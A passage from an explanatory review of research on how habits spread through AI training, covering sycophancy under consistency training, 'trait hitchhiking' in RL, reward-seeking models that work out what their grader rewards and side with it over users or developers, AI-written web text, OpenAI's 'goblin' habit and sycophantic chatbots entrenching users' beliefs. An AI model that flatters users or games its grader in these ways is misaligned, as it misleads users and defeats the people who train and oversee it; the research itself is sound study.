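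Africa and Mani explain the conflict by how the model answers prompts that contain no misleading cue. An ordinary model usually answers these plain prompts honestly, and consistency training extends those answers to prompts where a user pushes for a different one. A model that is already sycophantic may answer the plain prompts badly too, and the training then spreads those bad answers instead. This explanation makes sense in general but fits their own example poorly, because the plain prompt there asks for a greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer the model could agree with. The models may also have confirmed more wrong answers after BCT and ACT because the training damaged their arithmetic.

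### Habits that go along with reward

The same habit can also strengthen or stay unchanged depending on the questions a model trains on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned an answer someone had suggested. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained three models at each level.

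They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, changing the suggestion to see whether the answer changed with it. Models that had trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The influence of wrong suggestions stayed near zero in models that had trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no suggestions.

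Random guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that struggles with arithmetic does better by following suggestions that are right half the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore strengthens agreement, even though the reward is not based on agreement. Soubki and colleagues call such a habit a hitchhiker. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models may have learned in a similar way, since agreeing with the user was always correct in their first round of training.

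Soubki and colleagues use the selection term of the Price equation to describe how agreement grows, the same formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for RLHF. Its estimates, summed over 100 steps, came within 0.033 of the measured change on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always determines the answer.

The close match mostly confirms that the measurements were accurate, because the equation must hold by definition. The researchers note that it accounts for a change between two versions of a model but doesn't forecast later changes. Another of their experiments comes closer to a forecast. Before training a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, they found internal features whose activity correlated with right or wrong answers. In the first few training steps, features linked to right answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active,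 while unlinked features changed little overall. The initial correlation indicated the direction of change but not its size.

A habit spreads if training makes the answers that show it more probable, whether because they are correct, confident or consistent. This explanation is more general than one based on the habit's stability. Stability would matter in consistency training because that training favours agreement, but in other kinds of training an erratic habit could spread just as easily if it earned rewards.

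### Habits that work in many settings

Some habits help with only one kind of task, while others, such as checking an answer, can help with many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and provides that.

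A simplified example shows why training on varied tasks matters. Suppose a trick for one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as a general strategy that works equally well. Each training step multiplies the odds of a strategy it rewards by 1.1. After 100 steps on that one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 100 steps are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick is rewarded in ten steps and grows by a factor of 2.6, while the general strategy is rewarded in all 100 and grows by a factor of nearly 13,800. The general strategy ends up about 53 times as common as the trick on each kind of task. The example assumes that a reward on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy equally on all the others, which real training may not do.

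*Physics of RL* describes a fuller toy model with the same outcome. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. If the reasoning is right, it should also apply to useful habits such as checking, and to agreeing with users, if users are usually right across the training tasks.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. They report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that later versions sided more with the grader. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3 before and after its final stage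 of reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Neither result directly tests the prediction, because the two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training. A direct test would require training copies of one model for the same number of steps on narrower and wider sets of tasks.

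## Is this happening in the models people use?

In most experiments, researchers chose what a model trained on and tested it before and after. Developers of commercial models train on mixtures from many sources, change several things between releases and publish few details. The best-documented case in a released model is frequent use of the word "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward and then found it in text it was reusing for training. Evidence that overconfidence or sycophancy has spread in the same way is much weaker, because a rise from one release to the next can have many causes.

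### How much of the web did models write?

Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend heavily on the method. The estimate of 24 per cent from Visokay and colleagues covers every language, and their figure for pages entirely in English is 32.8 per cent. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English pages one month earlier. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training.

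Part of the difference is that Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a share θ of pages contains machine-written text. A detector that catches a share s of those pages, and wrongly flags a share f of the others, will flag this share of all pages:

flagged = θs + (1 − θ)f

The estimated share of machine-written pages, θ, is (flagged − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of machine-written text the detector catches and f is the share of human-written text it wrongly flags. Open Pangram caught about 72.5 per cent of machine-written English in tests on text it had not trained on. Bestvater and colleagues' version flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for these rates raises their figure from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent, still far below 32.8 per cent.

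The teams also prepared the text differently and used different cut-offs. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, so it evidently flags pages more readily than the other team's, although their model accounts for these false alarms. Neither study explains the rest of the gap. Both show a steep rise, but the current level is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

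New pages contain more machine-written text than old ones. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, according to the report's methodology, and these may not be typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found about 35 per cent, for websites newly published in mid-2025.

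A developer can reduce the share of model-written text by choosing pages carefully. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 29.5 per cent on .com sites but only about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. But reputable sources aren't always free of it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89 per cent of papers in PubMed Central, a large medical archive, showed such signs by the end of 2025. Search rankings don't seem to help either. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), model-written text dominated about 10 per cent of the sites that Bing returned for how-to searches, compared with 7 per cent of randomly chosen sites from after ChatGPT's launch.

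Machine-written pages also have a recognisable style. Dolezal and colleagues found that they were more positive than other pages, with an average score of 0.70 compared with 0.34, and more similar to each other in meaning. Months with more machine-written text did not have significantly more factual errors. Bestvater and colleagues found that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled in frequency since 2023. A model trained on these pages could learn to sound more cheerful, but neither study measured how much confidence or agreement the pages expressed.

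### Can developers filter it out?

Detectors work well on ordinary English prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models now match purpose-built detectors and almost never label human writing as AI-written. Mixed authorship is harder to judge. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but their error rates were noticeably higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

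Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of pages. Most pages are human-written, so even two unrelated detectors with the same flagging rates would agree on about 90 per cent by chance.

Detectors do worse in languages other than English. Open Pangram caught only 36.3 per cent of the machine-written text in Visokay and colleagues' multilingual test. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that publicly available detectors trained on English miss machine-written Kazakh and mislabel human writing as machine-written.

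Detectors can also miss text from new models. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, on mathematical writing by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the passages, and only 10.8 per cent of the proofs by GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' own text detector caught 27.4 per cent of those proofs, and 64.5 per cent after retraining on a small amount of text from the new models. Detectors therefore need regular updating. Visokay and colleagues allowed for one shift in detector accuracy after 2021, but not for a shift with each new model, so they may have underestimated recent growth.

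Suppose a developer filters a crawl in which 32.8 per cent of English pages contain machine-written text, using a detector that catches 72.5 per cent of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of the rest. About 12 per cent of the remaining pages would still contain machine-written text. The missed pages would come disproportionately from the models whose text the detector recognises least well.

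### How developers reuse model output

Developers also add model-written text on purpose, and filtering the web doesn't remove it. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) compares published descriptions of several model families. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 partly on synthetic "textbooks", added filtered web pages for Phi-2, and described the data for Phi-3 as public web data and text generated by language models. Meta and OpenAI reused some sources between early versions of Llama and GPT and added new web text. Since 2023, most developers have said little about their data.

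Vu and colleagues conclude that a typical update draws on both old and new data. This makes outright collapse less likely, as it did in the experiments that accumulated data.

Dolezal and colleagues expect machine-written web pages to affect mainly the first stage of training, because later stages mostly use newly generated data or interaction with an environment. But models often write that new data too. They wrote Olmo 3's preference pairs, for example, and sycophancy rose sharply at that stage. The text that developers have models write for later stages could therefore affect reasoning habits more than the text crawlers collect from the web.

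### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a developer's own account of a habit spreading in this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all answers but contained 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so mentions were almost 80 times as frequent in those answers as in the rest.

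OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with those words. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

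OpenAI then describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the words, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

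The evidence for the first half of the loop is strong, because OpenAI directly measured which answers the reward scored higher. It is less certain how much the reused answers contributed. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Reused text might have kept the habit going, but the original reward may also still have had an effect, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI does not report training a version without the reused examples.

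In response, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to suppress them. A word filter is practical here because the habit consists of particular words, though someone still had to notice that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Overconfidence and capitulation have no such obvious markers. When Blank and colleagues tried to remove the source of Olmo 3's sycophancy, they found almost no examples to delete.

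### Trends across released models

Researchers have also looked for amplification by comparing models released in different years. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, propose that repeated training on human feedback and model-written text makes models tell people what they want to hear. They collected published personality-test results for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. The tests score openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N), which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into a measure of social desirability:

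score = (O + C + A − N − E + 2) / 5

The score rose by 0.0466 a year, a trend very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000012). Over five years that adds up to almost a quarter of the scale. But based on the annual changes in the five traits, only about a quarter of the rise came from agreeableness, while a third came from conscientiousness and almost a quarter from falling neuroticism. A model that describes itself as organised and calm isn't necessarily flattering anyone, and even agreeableness, in these tests, is not the same as accepting a user's false claim.

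The study doesn't measure how much model-written text any of the 31 models trained on, so it can't link the trend to that text. Over the same period, developers also moved from models that continued text to assistants trained to be helpful and polite, which could raise the score by itself. Cadei and Internò call the hypothesis conceptual and acknowledge that undisclosed differences between commercial models may confound the trend.

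Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make the broader claim that many biases appear to be growing with each new generation of models. By "generation" they mean a new release, not a round of training on generated text. They cite five studies, published or posted between 2024 and 2026, all of which concern social judgements rather than overconfidence, sycophancy or self-confirmation. Two compare models' explicit statements about social groups with the associations they reveal indirectly. One found that models judge speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English, even when the content is identical. The other two cover judgements of character from faces and biases that models develop towards invented groups during a task.

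Marin-Llobet and colleagues give evidence that models exaggerate human biases, but it compares models with people or with training data, not with the earlier models whose text they were trained on. They also propose a loop in which biased models influence human decisions and the results become training data. They cite experiments for the first step but none for the second.

They write that alignment training has reduced the biases that models express openly, while hidden biases have continued to grow "as models scale". If hidden bias grows with size, a larger release could be more biased even if it wasn't trained on any model-written text.

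Developers change a model's data, rewards and standing instructions between releases, as well as its size, and they fix particular faults after complaints. Tülu 3 gave in to objections far less often than Olmo 3, a later model from the same institute, so a chart of releases would show a steep rise in this habit over time. But most of the gap closed when Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on answers from the two Qwen models used for Olmo 3. The choice of models used to generate the training answers could therefore account for most of the apparent trend.

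A trend can also reverse for reasons unrelated to recursion. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, an option users could select, in mid-March 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop to that removal and says it involved no new training. A fall in sycophancy between two releases would be as ambiguous as a rise, because a targeted fix could hide amplification still occurring elsewhere in training.

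### Models that train on each other's text

Most laboratory loops use a single model, but the web contains text from many models. Vu and colleagues simulated this with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B. One had a private set of science questions, the other had a private set of grade-school mathematics problems, and both had the same collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, both models wrote text by completing prompts from their private data, then trained on a mix of the original data and the pooled new text. The table shows prediction loss, where lower is better, and how similar the two models' answers were.

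| | Start | No model text | Half model text | All model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model's loss on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity of answers, science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity of answers, maths | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

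When half the training data came from models, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost almost no ability in its own. Training only on generated text did more damage, especially in mathematics. In both cases the two models' answers became more alike. A test with three models gave similar results.

The experiment measured knowledge and similarity, not reasoning habits, but simple arithmetic can illustrate what might happen to them. Suppose four models contribute equally to a pool of text, and one sounds too sure in 40 per cent of its answers while the others do so in 20 per cent. The pool's rate is 25 per cent. If every model copied the pool, the first model's rate would fall to 25 per cent and the others' would rise to it. If all four started at 40 per cent, they would stay there.

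Real models probably share some faults because their training data overlaps. Vu and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl. Pooling their outputs alone would preserve a shared fault, but the fault would grow only if something favoured it, such as a judge, a reward or a sampling method. Ren and colleagues found that biases kept growing when GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 learned from each other, which suggests that using several developers' models is not enough to prevent such growth.

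Vu and colleagues also simplified the setting. Their updates included no new human text, and their theory covers only linear models. They used at most three models, each with a clear speciality. Models with more similar knowledge would have less to gain from each other.

### The loop through users

Text from a model can also influence the people who later write web pages, rate answers and talk to chatbots. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how a chatbot influences people's beliefs, using GPT-5.1 and 557 participants. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from the chatbot. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

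| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, but discovers the mistake when they see 2, 8, 14. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm each guess. When the researchers told it to be enthusiastic and agreeable, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule, so flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

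Batista and Griffiths explain the result with the same calculation that applies to a Bayesian learner trained on its own output. If a chatbot gives people examples that fit their own guesses, each person becomes more certain, but the group's average belief doesn't change. This happens even if no one is biased, as long as people treat the examples as independent evidence.

The puzzle was abstract, and participants had little at stake. More people also dropped out when the examples were random: 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who received confirming examples. The uneven dropout could distort the size of the confidence gap, but probably not its direction, since the gap was 66 points.

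The loop closes only if the added certainty reaches a training set, which could happen through user ratings or people's decisions. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer who trained on such ratings would be rewarding the behaviour that had made users surer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased system and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Both sets of experiments examined how a model influenced people, but neither tested whether that influence reached the next model.
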